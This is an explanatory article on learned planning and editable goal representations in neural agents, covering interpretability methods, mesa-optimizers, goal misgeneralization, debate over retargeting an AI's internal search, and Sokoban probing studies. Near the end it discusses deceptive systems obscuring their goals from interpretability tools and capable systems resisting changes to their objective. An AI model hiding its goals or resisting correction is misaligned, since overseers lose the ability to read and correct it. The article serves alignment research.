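# Learned planning and changeable goal representations inside trained agents

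## What it means for a trained network to plan or to hold a goal

Learned planning is planning that a neural network acquires during training, without its designers building in a planner. Some networks trained only to act well have internal activity that represents their future moves or the place they are heading towards. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, look for such activity and try to alter it. One reason they do this is for AI safety. If a system represents its goal separately from other information, people might be able to read that goal before the system acts on it, and perhaps rewrite it.

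A neural network is a series of simple arithmetic steps arranged in layers. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers that stay fixed once training ends. Its activations are the numbers passed between layers, and they change with each input. A policy network takes in a situation, such as a chess position or a picture of a maze, and outputs a probability for each possible action. In reinforcement learning, the network tries actions, and the training procedure makes those that led to reward more probable. An agent trained this way is model-free if its designers neither give it a separate model of its environment nor train it to learn one, so nothing in its design predicts, for example, what a chess board will look like three moves later.

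In game-playing programs, planning has usually happened outside the policy network. MuZero, the example that Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, give, runs a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search on a model of its environment. The procedure grows a tree of possible continuations from the present position and spends most of its effort on the branches that look promising. It estimates how good each new position is, passes the estimate back to the moves that led there, and after many rounds plays the move that has held up best. People wrote that search; the network only supplies guesses to it. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, left the search out and studied the policy network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero alone, which still plays strong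 chess in a single pass through its layers. (The version they used had learned by imitating the output of an earlier model's tree search, so it isn't model-free in the strict sense, but nobody had put a search inside it.)

### Heuristics, look-ahead and search

A heuristic maps features of the present situation directly to an action. A chess network might play a knight fork, an attack on two pieces at once, because the arrangement of the pieces allows it, without representing what happens next. Look-ahead means choosing the present action by using internal representations of later actions or states. Search also requires the network to generate several possible courses of action, compare them and pick one. Jenner and colleagues distinguish look-ahead from search, and claim only that the network they studied looks ahead along a single line of play.

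Bush and colleagues characterize planning by three requirements: the agent must form plans (sequences of possible future actions), it must evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence what it does. The definition doesn't specify how many plans the agent must evaluate, so it falls somewhere between look-ahead and search.

A plan representation is internal activity that encodes future actions and also influences what the agent does. The definition requires influence because activity can encode future actions without any planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a language model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. An observer could probably predict many later numbers from its activations, yet the task needs no planning. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) turns the same idea into a test. An internal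 feature counts as planning if it encodes a later word and shapes the words leading up to it. If it encodes the word but has an effect only immediately before the word appears, the paper classes it as improvisation.

### Three policies in one maze

In one simple example, a mouse starts in the bottom left square of a five-by-five maze and the cheese is in the top right. The designers happen to train it only on mazes where the rule "up if the way is open, otherwise right" leads to the cheese. This training could produce at least three policies.

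The corner policy follows only that rule. The pointer policy stores the cheese's square in its activations and takes any open step that brings the mouse closer to it, measuring distance as rows plus columns and preferring up when two steps qualify. The route policy traces the open routes to the cheese, compares their lengths and takes the first step of the shortest, also preferring up in a tie. In every training maze, all three policies take the same steps and earn the same reward.

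The corner policy is a heuristic, and the route policy searches. The pointer policy is harder to classify because it represents a destination but none of the steps on the way. It has a goal representation (internal activity that encodes what or where the agent is steering towards, and influences its behaviour) without any look-ahead. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard, under which the encoding must exist before the action begins, allow different means in different surroundings, and last while the action runs. The pointer policy's stored square meets all three conditions, because it is there before the first step, works under any arrangement of walls, and remains until the mouse arrives.

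The three policies behave differently in new mazes. If the cheese is in the bottom right and the bottom row is open, the corner policy still climbs to the top right, while the other two go to the cheese. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran this experiment with a real network in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained it with the cheese always in the upper right corner, then placed the cheese at random, and the agent ignored it and went to the corner. A maze with a wall can distinguish the pointer policy from the route policy. If the mouse starts in the middle of the grid, with the cheese two squares above it and a wall in between, the only path to the cheese may begin with a step down. The pointer policy then stalls because no open step brings the mouse nearer to the cheese, while the route policy steps down.

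Behaviour alone doesn't show whether a network plans or holds a goal, though. A heuristic with one extra rule, "if a wall stands between mouse and cheese, step back", gets through that maze too, and someone can write a longer list of rules for each harder maze. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists what an observer would need to identify a goal from behaviour: full observability, an agent that maximizes its utility perfectly and generalizes perfectly to new environments, and freedom to design those environments. According to the paper, agents built on language models probably don't meet these conditions. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argue in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that whether a system optimizes depends on the algorithm inside it. Their example is a bottle cap,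 which reliably keeps water in the bottle but runs no procedure aimed at doing so.

### Four tools for looking inside

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a fact from a network's activations. In the common linear kind, the score for each possible answer *k* is a weighted sum of the activations, *w*ₖ · *g*, where *g* is the list of activations and *w*ₖ is the list of weights learned for that answer. To probe for the cheese's square, researchers need mazes with the cheese in different places, because otherwise the correct answer would never change.

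A probe should work well on the pointer policy, but it may also work well on the corner policy, because the cheese is visible in the input and early layers can pass its position along even if nothing later uses it. Bush and colleagues partly control for this by training the same kind of probe on the raw input, which shows how much the probe can compute by itself. This baseline doesn't show whether the network uses the information. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that networks encode properties their task doesn't need, and that probes could recover a property well above chance even when it was distributed as random noise. When a probe fails, the information may be absent or the probe may be too simple to extract it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes.

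Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information that a probe finds in its activations. Researchers run the network on a maze with the cheese on the left and save some of its activations. They then run it on the same maze with the cheese on the right, replace the same activations with the saved ones, and watch where the mouse goes. With the pointer policy, the mouse turns left if they have replaced the activations the policy uses to locate the cheese. Patching doesn't change where the mouse goes under the corner policy, however accurate the probe was.

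Patching can also distinguish the pointer policy from the route policy. If we copy in activity from a maze with an extra wall further along the shorter route, the pointer policy's next step stays the same, because it checks only the squares next to the mouse. The route policy's next step can change. That change would not prove that the network searches, since a network that traced only one route would also react to a wall on it. A network that searches must also encode the losing route before it chooses, and that route must affect the comparison.

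What a patch shows depends on its direction. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) distinguish in *How to use and interpret activation patching* between putting corrupted activity into a good run, which shows what the behaviour needs, and putting good activity into a corrupted run, which shows what is enough to restore it. Suppose the pointer policy stores the cheese's row in one component and its column in another. Corrupting either one sends the mouse to the wrong square, but when both are corrupted, restoring only one doesn't correct the mouse's path. If the policy instead stores two full copies of the cheese's square, either of which is enough to guide the mouse, corrupting one copy has no effect. A researcher who tried only that would wrongly conclude that the copy is irrelevant. Patching also tests only the particular difference between the two inputs, so its results can't be assumed to hold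 for inputs unlike them.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) set a still stricter standard in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They argue that patching can show that editing a component changes the output on the tested inputs, but not that the component is the only mechanism or that the behaviour would have failed without it. They graded 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the method supports. That figure is uncertain because the grading depends on how one reads verbs like "encodes".

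Ablation is blunter than patching. It sets a component to zero, or to its average over many inputs, to test how the network's behavior changes. This removes everything the component carries, so a mouse that gets lost after an ablation may have lost track of the cheese, the walls or its own position. Other components can also compensate for the ablated one, which can make an important component look minor. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which backup components made up for about 70% of the lost contribution.

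A steering vector is a fixed pattern that researchers add to a network's activations to change its behaviour without retraining. Success shows that they can influence the behaviour, but not that the network stores a goal. For example, a pattern added close to the output of the corner policy could make "left" the most probable action and send the mouse left, even though the policy stores no destination. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists suspected reasons why the method often fails: the addition can push activations outside the range that later layers received in training, it can change unrelated features, and the right strength may vary between inputs.

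Researchers often report the effect of such edits in log odds. For an action with probability *p*, the log odds are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A probability of 50% means odds of 1 to 1 and log odds of 0. If a patch lowers these log odds by 1, the odds fall to *e*⁻¹, about 0.37 to 1, and the probability falls to 0.37/1.37, or about 27%. The same drop in log odds from a probability of 99% leaves about 97%. The edit changes the network's internal scores equally in both cases but barely changes the probability in the second, which is one reason Heimersheim and Nanda prefer measures based on differences between scores.

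### Changing the plan, the place or the kind of outcome

Reports of edited "goals" can describe different things. An edit to a plan does not change the destination. If researchers edit the route policy's activations to mark the short route as closed, the mouse takes the long way to the same cheese. Bush and colleagues made this kind of edit when they steered an agent onto a longer path through a puzzle that it still solved.

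Editing a stored location changes where the network represents the goal object. If we overwrite the square stored in the pointer policy with an empty corner, the mouse walks to that corner using the same procedure as before. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) did this to a real maze network in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* by changing a single activation.

Changing the kind of outcome the mouse seeks is harder than changing the location. Suppose the maze also contains a bowl of water. After an edit to the kind of outcome, the mouse would go to the water in every maze without anyone specifying the bowl's square. In a single maze, a location edit that points to the bowl would produce the same behaviour, so the test is to move the bowl and leave the edit unchanged. The pointer policy may have no activations that can be edited to change the kind of outcome. Its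 activations hold a square, and that square is the cheese's because the weights copy the position of cheese-coloured pixels into the store. The proposal to "retarget the search", which would align an AI by rewriting the target of its internal search, depends on an edit to the kind of outcome.

### Optimizers inside, wrong aims outside

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. Training is itself an optimizer, because it searches through possible weights. If the trained network is also an optimizer, they call it a mesa-optimizer and its objective a mesa-objective, which may differ from the objective used in training. The route policy is a minimal mesa-optimizer if it represents its criterion for ranking routes internally. The pointer policy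 is not one, although it has a target. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to produce coherent objectives, but acknowledge in a footnote that it may be neither necessary nor sufficient.

Goal misgeneralization, by contrast, is defined by behaviour. An agent keeps its skills in new situations but uses them for an aim other than the intended one. Langosco and colleagues define this formally as a case where reward in the new environment is low, but the agent's path τ is more probable under a mixture of reward-seeking policies than under a mixture of policies without an aim, *p*_agt(τ) > *p*_dev(τ). They say it requires training varied enough to teach robust skills, and a proxy, such as the top right corner, that correlates with reward in training but not later. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the idea beyond reinforcement learning to any kind of learning.

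The corner policy misgeneralizes when it walks competently to an empty corner, even though it contains no search and no stored destination. By contrast, the pointer policy stuck behind the wall fails only in skill.

### Is there a target to find?

All three policies are implicit steerers, meaning that their behaviour reliably brings about an outcome although nobody built a goal module into them. The corner policy doesn't represent that outcome separately, because the same few connections encode both the aim and the skill of reaching it. Swapping its "up" and "down" outputs therefore won't reliably send the mouse to the bottom right. The network will still check whether the way up is open and then step down, often into a wall. A thermostat, by contrast, does no searching, but its goal can be changed separately with a dial.

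*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that trained networks generally have no internal setting that can be adjusted to change their goal, because many different internal arrangements can produce the same goal. The paper reports an experiment with up to 1,000 small linear networks, each trained on one of two tasks. A classifier given the raw weights did no better than chance at identifying which task each network had learned. This result is a reason to doubt that goals can be read from weights. It bears less on activations, where a target like the pointer policy's would be detectable because it changes from maze to maze. To find out whether a particular implicit steerer has an adjustable goal, someone has to look for an edit that changes where the system ends up, leaves its skill at getting there intact, and still works in situations that weren't used to find the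 edit.

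## The proposal to retarget the search, and the arguments about it

If a system holds its goal separately from its skill, someone who can edit its internals might be able to change the goal and keep the skill. Alignment researcher John Wentworth based a 2022 proposal on this idea. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, he notes that people often outline an elaborate scheme for aligning AI, then add that it would work much better with great interpretability tools. He argues that anyone with such tools could drop the scheme, find the search process inside the trained system and rewrite what it searches for. He calls this "Just Retarget the Search".

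The proposal addresses inner alignment, which means getting a trained system to pursue the chosen objective and not some other one that earned the same reward in training. The other half of the alignment problem, outer alignment, means choosing an objective that people would be glad to have an AI pursue. Inner alignment can fail even when the designers choose a sensible objective. Suppose the cheese was the only yellow object in every training maze. The route policy might then rank routes by whether they lead to something yellow, and nobody would notice until a maze contained another yellow object, such as a lemon.

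### Two assumptions and a procedure

Wentworth assumes that the AI ends up with an internal concept that people could use as a target, such as human values, what the user intends, human mimicry (acting as a person would) or corrigibility (roughly, accepting correction from people). This requires some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that the structure of the world favours certain high-level concepts, so that different minds studying it arrive at similar ones. He also assumes that Hubinger and colleagues' argument for mesa-optimizers holds, and that the system develops a general-purpose search. Such a search is retargetable because it looks for ways to reach whatever goal it is given as input.

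Researchers would then identify the search process and the internal concept that matches the target they want, and connect the two by rewiring the network or setting the search's input state. In the mouse's case, they would find its concept of cheese and feed that into the comparison of routes in place of yellowness. The mouse would then go to the cheese in every maze, whether or not it contained a lemon. This edit changes the kind of outcome the mouse seeks, not just a stored location.

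Wentworth says that retargeting "completely and totally eliminates" the inner alignment problem. Training shapes a network's objective indirectly, by rewarding behaviour, and many objectives fit the same rewards. Retargeting sets the objective directly, so it no longer matters which objective training produced. Outer alignment remains unsolved, because someone still has to choose the target. Wentworth still considers this real progress, because he thinks other schemes tend to move the hard part of the problem from one black box to another.

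He also lists what the short version leaves out. Researchers would probably have to write their target in the AI's internal vocabulary, since they may not find an existing concept that fits. They would need experiments to learn which targets that vocabulary can express (he guesses that user intention or human mimicry would be easier than human values). They would also probably have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, while it is only partly formed, so that the system doesn't become misaligned before they edit it.

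Wentworth considers those details fairly straightforward. He worries more about superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal, and he doesn't think the method is robust enough to try there. If either assumption fails, he expects many rival schemes to suffer too. He adds that a system without retargetable search may not be very dangerous, but that holds only if dangerous intelligence needs such a search.

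### What counts as general-purpose search

Many readers took "search" to mean producing complete plans and throwing out the bad ones, which Wentworth calls babble and prune. He answered them in a follow-up, *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022). Someone planning a trip to the grocery store, he points out, works from the constraints instead of listing possible trips and comparing them. If their calendar is tight and there are plenty of stores, they pick a time first and leave the choice of store for later. Frozen food has to get home quickly, which favours going at the end of the day. Each of these considerations rules out many plans at once, without the person having to imagine a whole trip.

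He therefore defines general-purpose search by its inputs and outputs. It takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. The definition leaves open which steps the search uses to find the plan.

Subgoals are central to his argument. A program looking for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle can first look for routes from Los Angeles to Sacramento, using the same method with a different destination. A process that calls itself like this has to accept many goals, since each subproblem has a different one. On this account, a search is retargetable because it needs to be to work well, whether or not anyone wants to redirect it.

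Efficient search also needs heuristics, which here means rules of thumb that tell the search where to look first (the corner policy's heuristic, by contrast, picks an action directly). The path-finding algorithm A* shows how they work. For each square *n* it has reached, A* computes

*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*),

where *g*(*n*) is the number of steps taken so far and *h*(*n*) is an estimate of the number still to go. It then extends the path with the lowest *f*. In the five-by-five maze, with the mouse in the bottom left and the cheese in the top right, take a square that is two columns and three rows short of the cheese. Its *h* is 5. If the mouse can get there in three steps, *f* is 8. If walls force a five-step detour, *f* is 10, and the algorithm tries more promising squares first.

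That estimate comes from problem relaxation, in which the searcher ignores some constraints and uses the solution to the easier problem as a guide to the full one. In a maze without walls, the shortest route has as many steps as there are rows and columns to cross, so that number serves as *h*. Wentworth's own example uses straight-line distance. Relaxation works on many kinds of problem, so a system that has learned it can produce new heuristics for new goals.

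Some heuristics also carry over to new goals unchanged. If the target moves from the cheese to a bowl of water in the bottom right corner, the same formula gives the example square an *h* of 2 + 1 = 3. Similarly, picking a time first helps a person with a crowded calendar plan a holiday, a workout or a meeting.

Wentworth attributes this to constraints coming mostly from the environment. Physics, the law, money and time limit nearly everything a person might attempt, and the same few limits tend to matter most. He also argues from natural abstraction that distant parts of the world affect each other mainly through a few summary quantities, because noise wipes out the rest. Learning to influence those quantities therefore helps with many goals. Storing the solutions to common subproblems speeds up the search for the same reason.

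### Would training produce such a search?

Wentworth thinks training will produce a retargetable search, mainly because it favours compact solutions. When a policy needs fewer parameters, more of the others can take any value without affecting it. Compact policies therefore fill more of the space of possible weights, and training is more likely to find one. If the training tasks vary widely, a few general pieces need fewer parameters than many specialized ones, and one retargetable search can handle every subproblem. Thane Ruthenis, commenting on the follow-up, argued that there is also a more direct pressure, because agents in the real world keep meeting situations for which they can't have memorized a response, and some of these are fatal to an agent that can't work one out.

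Ivan Vendrov had earlier argued that training does not select for inner search. The follow-up moved him substantially towards expecting algorithms like A*, but he still rejected the argument from compactness. He thought networks generalize because of weight decay, a training penalty that favours small weights rather than short descriptions. He asked why, if most parameters really were free, people couldn't shrink GPT-3, a large language model, to a tenth or a hundredth of its size. In practice, he said, performance dropped dramatically beyond about a twofold reduction.

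Lucius Bushnaq replied that if half the directions in the space of weights are free, training already has a large region to hit. He added that free directions need not correspond to individual parameters that someone could delete. He also had some mathematics suggesting that small weights and short descriptions may be nearly equivalent, and Vendrov agreed that a proof would matter to his own view.

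Vendrov also observed that subproblems favour search only in recurrent networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly. Transformers, the design behind most language models, pass each input through a fixed stack of layers once. This limit is weaker when a model writes out its reasoning, because each new word goes through the stack again, but part of the search is then in the text.

Even if training does produce a search, researchers still have to recognize it. Oliver Sourbut objected that Wentworth's definition seems to include matrix inversion, a fixed formula that can fit a line to any set of data without proposing or weighing alternatives. He would reserve the word "search" for processes that propose alternatives and weigh them. *Searching for Search* (2022) says more broadly that researchers don't really know what search is in general, and that the space of search algorithms seems much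 larger and more flexible than the usual examples suggest. A tool designed to detect something like A* could easily miss other kinds of search.

### Search is expensive

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, debated the proposal with Wentworth in the comments on the original post. He found it an interesting baseline but thought that the systems we care about probably won't perform retargetable search. When Evan R. Murphy asked why, Shah answered that predicting such search means making a very specific claim about how intelligence works, that people know very little about the subject, and that the arguments for the claim seemed weak.

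Shah also argued that search takes far more computation than heuristics do, and that training strongly selects for efficiency. A plan with a hundred steps and ten options at each step has 10¹⁰⁰ versions, and a model limited to 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations can examine only a tiny fraction of them. He could imagine a model that considers ten plans, or even a million, and picks the best. Most of the work would then go into producing the plans, so changing the criterion for picking one might not solve the problem.

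If the quality of a system's plans follows a bell curve, the best of ten plans will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million about 4.9. But selection can only choose among the plans the system generates. If training has led the mouse to generate only routes to yellow objects, editing it to rank those routes by their closeness to cheese may still not get it to the cheese.

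Wentworth replied that Shah seemed to be thinking of brute-force guessing, which isn't what A* does. Under the follow-up, Leon Lang asked whether search doesn't still need some guessing in the end. Wentworth agreed that it can, but only after the searcher has reduced the problem to small pieces. Suppose a plan has six independent features, and one setting in ten is right for each. Guessing whole plans takes about a million tries on average, but a searcher that can check each feature separately needs only about sixty. This answers the worry about computation for problems that can be split up this way, though it doesn't show how many important problems can be.

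The dispute resumed after OpenAI released its o-series models, which reason at length before they answer. Ruthenis found it ironic that AI developers had adopted the inefficient kind of search, and argued that people could retarget it easily by changing the prompt or the program that scores the answers. Shah agreed that near-future systems would be easy to redirect with a prompt, as chatbots already were. But better results from longer thinking don't show that a model has an explicitly represented goal that someone could rewrite. If prompting kept working up to superintelligence, he said, alignment would have turned out not to be a problem, and no one would need to retarget anything.

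### Heuristics that serve one goal

Shah separately objected to retargeting A* itself, because an editor would have to change the heuristic as well as the goal. He thought good heuristics were very specific to both the setting and the goal, and would become more so as systems improved. Wentworth answered by pointing to problem relaxation and to heuristics that depend only on the environment.

The mouse could estimate distance in either of two ways. It might add the rows and columns between a square and whatever target it receives, in which case moving the target changes the estimates automatically. Or training might have given it a stored table of the number of steps from each square to the cheese's usual corner. Such a table can account for walls, so it guides the search better than the formula does in familiar mazes, but it's useless for finding the water.

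Mark Xu made the same point with the chess engine Stockfish. Its search could pursue other goals on a chessboard, but the engine is fast because it uses specialized heuristics to judge whether a move is likely to win. Xu imagined retargeting it to maximize the largest number of pawns it ever has. Taken literally, this goal is trivial, because each side starts with eight pawns and can't gain more, but keeping as many pawns as possible would illustrate the same point. The engine could still generate legal moves and follow lines of play, but it could no longer use its judgement of who is winning to choose which lines to follow. Someone would probably also have to recompute the whole endgame table, which lists the outcomes of positions with few pieces left.

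Xu took this to mean that an internal concept of human values isn't enough. The system must also be able to estimate the long-run effects of its actions on those values, and it would probably need an entirely separate learning process to acquire the heuristics for that. He expected good heuristics to multiply the speed of a search, so general methods couldn't compete. In his example, shuffling ten items until they are in order takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average, while quicksort, a standard sorting algorithm, needs about 24 comparisons.

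The sorting example supports Xu's argument less than the chess example does. Quicksort is specialized for sorting, but it sorts by any criterion it receives (price, date, length), so it is both fast and retargetable, which is roughly the combination Wentworth hopes for. Stockfish's judgement of winning chances is specialized for the goal of winning. Much of this disagreement is about whether a capable AI's skills will be more like quicksort or more like Stockfish's judgement.

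Other commenters replied that very specialized systems wouldn't be general intelligences, which pose most of the danger. A general system has to handle tasks that weren't in its training, so it can't depend on heuristics for just a few goals. Xu answered that general systems can still be much better at some things than at others. People are far better at seeking status than at building large cubes of iron, though they could do either. Similarly, a retargeted AI might pursue human values so clumsily that it lost out to unedited AIs.

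His opponent expected less competition because he thought people with such good tools could probably retarget all the relevant AIs, which would then serve human values inefficiently but well enough. This part of the argument depends on how many unedited rivals a retargeted system would face, which can't be determined through interpretability.

### The part that sets the subgoals

Shah described two designs a learned searcher might have. In one, the whole system is an A* search. Its weights hold a high-level model of the world, a set of possible actions and a single goal, and at each moment it takes the first action of the best plan. In the other, A* is only a subroutine. The rest of the system generates a useful subgoal, turns it into a search problem with suitable heuristics, passes it to the subroutine and carries out the plan it returns.

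He thought the proposal had a problem in both cases. A system that only searches for one goal has no obvious need for a general search, and training could fill it with heuristics specific to that goal. A subroutine may well be general, but it has no lasting goal of its own, so changing its input once would change only one task. The part that needs aligning would be whatever sets those tasks, because it determines what the system pursues overall.

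Wentworth said he was imagining roughly the subroutine, except that the search does much of the formulating itself. For example, the search for a route to Seattle creates the subproblem of reaching Sacramento. He would therefore rewrite only the "outermost call", the goal that starts the process, and let the search choose subgoals that serve it.

Shah had asked why training wouldn't already have put a fixed concept of reward in that place, if a fixed concept there does no harm. Wentworth answered that the system needs to call the search on new subproblems as they arise, so the search must stay retargetable even if its outermost goal doesn't change. Shah accepted that a learned program could plausibly have this structure and saw no very strong reason why retargeting would fail on it. He still expected real systems to rely more on skills tuned to their training and less on search, and he was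 unsure where the concepts would be.

They also disagreed about whether an adult human could be retargeted. Shah doubted that it would be easy, even for someone able to read and edit the brain. Wentworth expected it to work, although the result would be quite unlike a normal person. His example was a man called Benito, whose job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, resolving neighbours' complaints at a party and shipping books abroad by Christmas. Since people can take on such arbitrary tasks and work out how to do them, Wentworth concluded that something in them accepts goals as inputs.

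The example is better evidence for a retargetable process than for a replaceable outermost goal. Benito presumably took on these tasks for reasons such as pay or loyalty, and someone who wanted to retarget him would have to find and replace those reasons. Wentworth concedes that most people spend most of their time acting on stored habits and, when pressed, are unsure what to aim their search at.

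### Weak tools and hidden targets

Shah also preferred more elaborate schemes because they are still somewhat useful when interpretability tools are poor. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. Even if the tools can only show whether particular neurons are active, one debater could use them to show that the other is thinking about synthesizing pathogens. Retargeting can't use such partial information, because the editor has to find the search and the place where its goal enters. Wentworth didn't dispute this, and agreed that it was one of the points their disagreement depended on, along with whether the systems would contain retargetable search at all.

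Another commenter suggested a use for tools that can read a target but not rewrite it. Researchers could retrain the system with different settings, check the target as soon as a stable one appears, and repeat until they get the one they want. This would be expensive, though they might not need to finish every training run. The tools could be less capable than those needed for retargeting, but they would still have to read a whole goal correctly, which is far harder than spotting an active neuron.

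Researchers might misread the goals of a deceptive system. One critic of the proposal noted that such a system would try to obscure its goals, so retargeting needs tools it can't fool. Even without deception, a network's intentions may be hard to find. Researchers can find its concept of a cat by showing it pictures of cats and seeing which neurons respond, but they have no set of pictures that would let them find its intentions this way.

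One suggested answer to deception is to run the tools almost continuously from the start of training, so that researchers see a goal as it emerges, before the system can hide it. Editing the goal early might also help because a capable system would have reason to resist changes to its objective. If the objective is already right by then, that resistance would protect the objective from later changes.

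But early in training, a network may not yet have learned the concept that researchers want it to aim at. They would have to retarget the search after the network learns the concept and before it can conceal or defend its goal. Nobody in the exchange showed that training always leaves time between those two points.

### Concepts too fuzzy to point at

A network may also represent the concept only imprecisely, because it learns to represent things only as precisely as its training requires. Suppose a model has learned "what the user wants" from conversations in which people's requests always matched their interests. An editor points the search at that concept, and the model behaves well for a while, but later it learns to tell requests from interests. The pointer resolution problem then arises because the old concept has two possible successors and the edit doesn't determine which one the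 search will follow.

A similar difficulty arises if an eighteenth-century altruist asks whether animals have souls in order to decide whether to eat meat. The altruist probably cares about something closer to whether animals can suffer. We might answer the question as it was meant, or explain at length why "soul" is the wrong word. Either way, we have to work out which modern idea is the right successor to the old one, and we can't tell from the word "soul" alone.

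Even if researchers define the target precisely, the edit can only point to concepts that the network has. Wentworth suggests that people write the target in the AI's internal vocabulary, but that vocabulary may lack the distinctions they need. Improving the network's concepts by hand looks much harder than redirecting its search.

One possible remedy is to include the target in the training signal at every step, so that the network refines the relevant concept as it becomes more capable. Researchers must then specify the target well, since training on a weak proxy is risky, but they may need such a specification for retargeting anyway. The remedy also makes the proposal less simple, because the outcome again depends on training rather than on a single edit.

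### What the proposal requires

Retargeting works only if four conditions all hold. Experiments on game-playing networks provide evidence about these conditions, partly because each would look different if it failed.

The search must be separable from its heuristics, so that an editor can change what the system searches for without damaging its ability to search. If the same connections control both, an edit that turns the mouse away from the lemon may also make it run into walls.

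Retargeting requires the network to store the target somewhere people can edit it, and later computation must read it from there. The network might hold several copies of the target, so that editing one has no effect. Or it might recompute the target from the input at every step, so an edit to its activations would last only one step and the mouse would turn back. A change to the weights that produce the target would last longer, but those weights may also be used for other computations.

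The heuristics must still work for the new target, or the system must be able to generate replacements. Otherwise the edited mouse sets off for the water but takes long detours or gets stuck, while an unedited mouse still reaches the lemon efficiently. Testing the edited mouse only in open mazes would hide this problem, since almost any heuristic succeeds there.

Finally, the network needs an internal concept of the desired outcome that is precise enough to aim at and in a form the search can use as a goal. A network could recognize cheese in one component while its search, like the pointer policy, accepts only a square as its goal. An editor would then have to build the connection between the concept and the square.

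## Behavioural tests and probes in Sokoban agents

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull, so some pushes are irreversible. A box in a corner can't be moved again, and a box against an outer wall can only slide along it. One bad push can make a level unsolvable, but the game continues with no sign that this has happened. An agent that always makes the push that looks best at the moment will make many levels unsolvable, so it helps to work out where every box will go before pushing any.

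Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained agents on Sokoban to test whether planning could arise without a built-in planner. Each level has four boxes and four targets in an eight-by-eight playing area, and the training set contains 900,000 levels. The agent earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target. It lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step. To make harder sets, they kept only levels that a trained network had failed to solve in ten attempts.

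### A memory shaped like the board

The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent network whose memory has the same layout as the board. In the most studied version, each of three layers has a cell state, its longer-lasting memory, with 32 numbers for every square. A layer updates a square's numbers using those of the square and its neighbours, with the same weights everywhere on the board. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times. Each round is called a tick. If *s* is the memory, *i*ₜ is the encoded board at time *t*, and *f* is one run through the layers, then

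*s*ₜ = *f*(*f*(*f*(*s*ₜ₋₁, *i*ₜ), *i*ₜ), *i*ₜ).

The memory carries over to the next move, so the network can continue a computation it began earlier. Information spreads mainly from neighbour to neighbour, though each layer also receives averages and maximums for the whole board. After the third tick, ordinary layers turn the result into a probability for each move and an estimate of future reward. The agent is model-free and has no built-in search.

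### The case from behaviour

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, reasoning that a planner should cope with new layouts, learn from few examples and do better with more time to think. After a billion training steps, their agent solved 99% of unseen levels from the easiest set. A large network without recurrence (a ResNet) solved 96%, and I2A, an agent with built-in simulated look-ahead, solved 84%. With seven boxes on the board instead of four, the agent's success rate fell by 3.5%, compared with 18.5% for a small DRC with one layer and one tick. When the training set had only 10,000 levels, the agent did 6.5% worse on new levels than on its training levels, and the small DRC did 33.5% worse.

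To test whether more thinking time helps, Guez and colleagues held the agent still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while its network kept running. Success on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%, while a recurrent network without the grid-shaped memory showed no gain. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues later trained their own DRC in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) and measured a gain of 4.7% from six of these "thinking steps". The success rate dropped slightly with more than sixteen steps.

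Extra time could help an agent even if it does not plan. Information about a distant wall may need several updates to reach the squares around a box. A heuristic that marks squares where boxes get stuck, or that estimates the distance to the nearest target, would become more accurate as that information spread. The choice of levels may also enlarge the effect. The medium set consists of levels that a small DRC failed to solve with its memory wiped at every step, so it probably over-represents levels where memory and extra computation help. Bush and colleagues examined the inside of a DRC to find out whether complex learned heuristics could explain the behaviour.

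### Reading a plan square by square

Researchers guessed that a network planning in Sokoban would store its plan locally, and they defined two concepts for each square. The agent's approach direction records whether the agent will step onto the square again and, if so, from which side it will next arrive. The box push direction records whether the agent will push a box off the square and, if so, which way it will push the next one. Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct values depend on what the agent goes on to do, so researchers can fill them in only after the episode.

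The main probes receive only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for one square. Each probe has five possible answers and therefore 160 weights, far too few to trace a route across the board by itself. Because the correct answer for most squares is "never", Bush and colleagues scored the probes by macro F1. The F1 score for an answer combines two measures: how often the probe is right when it gives that answer, and the share of true cases it finds. Macro F1 is the average of this score over the five answers. If 90% of squares are "never", a probe that always says "never" is 90% accurate but has a macro F1 of only about 0.19.

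For both concepts and in all three layers, probes on the network's memory scored far higher than probes on the raw board. Giving a probe the surrounding three-by-three patch helped considerably with the raw board but hardly at all with the memory. The network's memory at each square apparently already contained the information about what would happen there, so the probes probably didn't compute it themselves.

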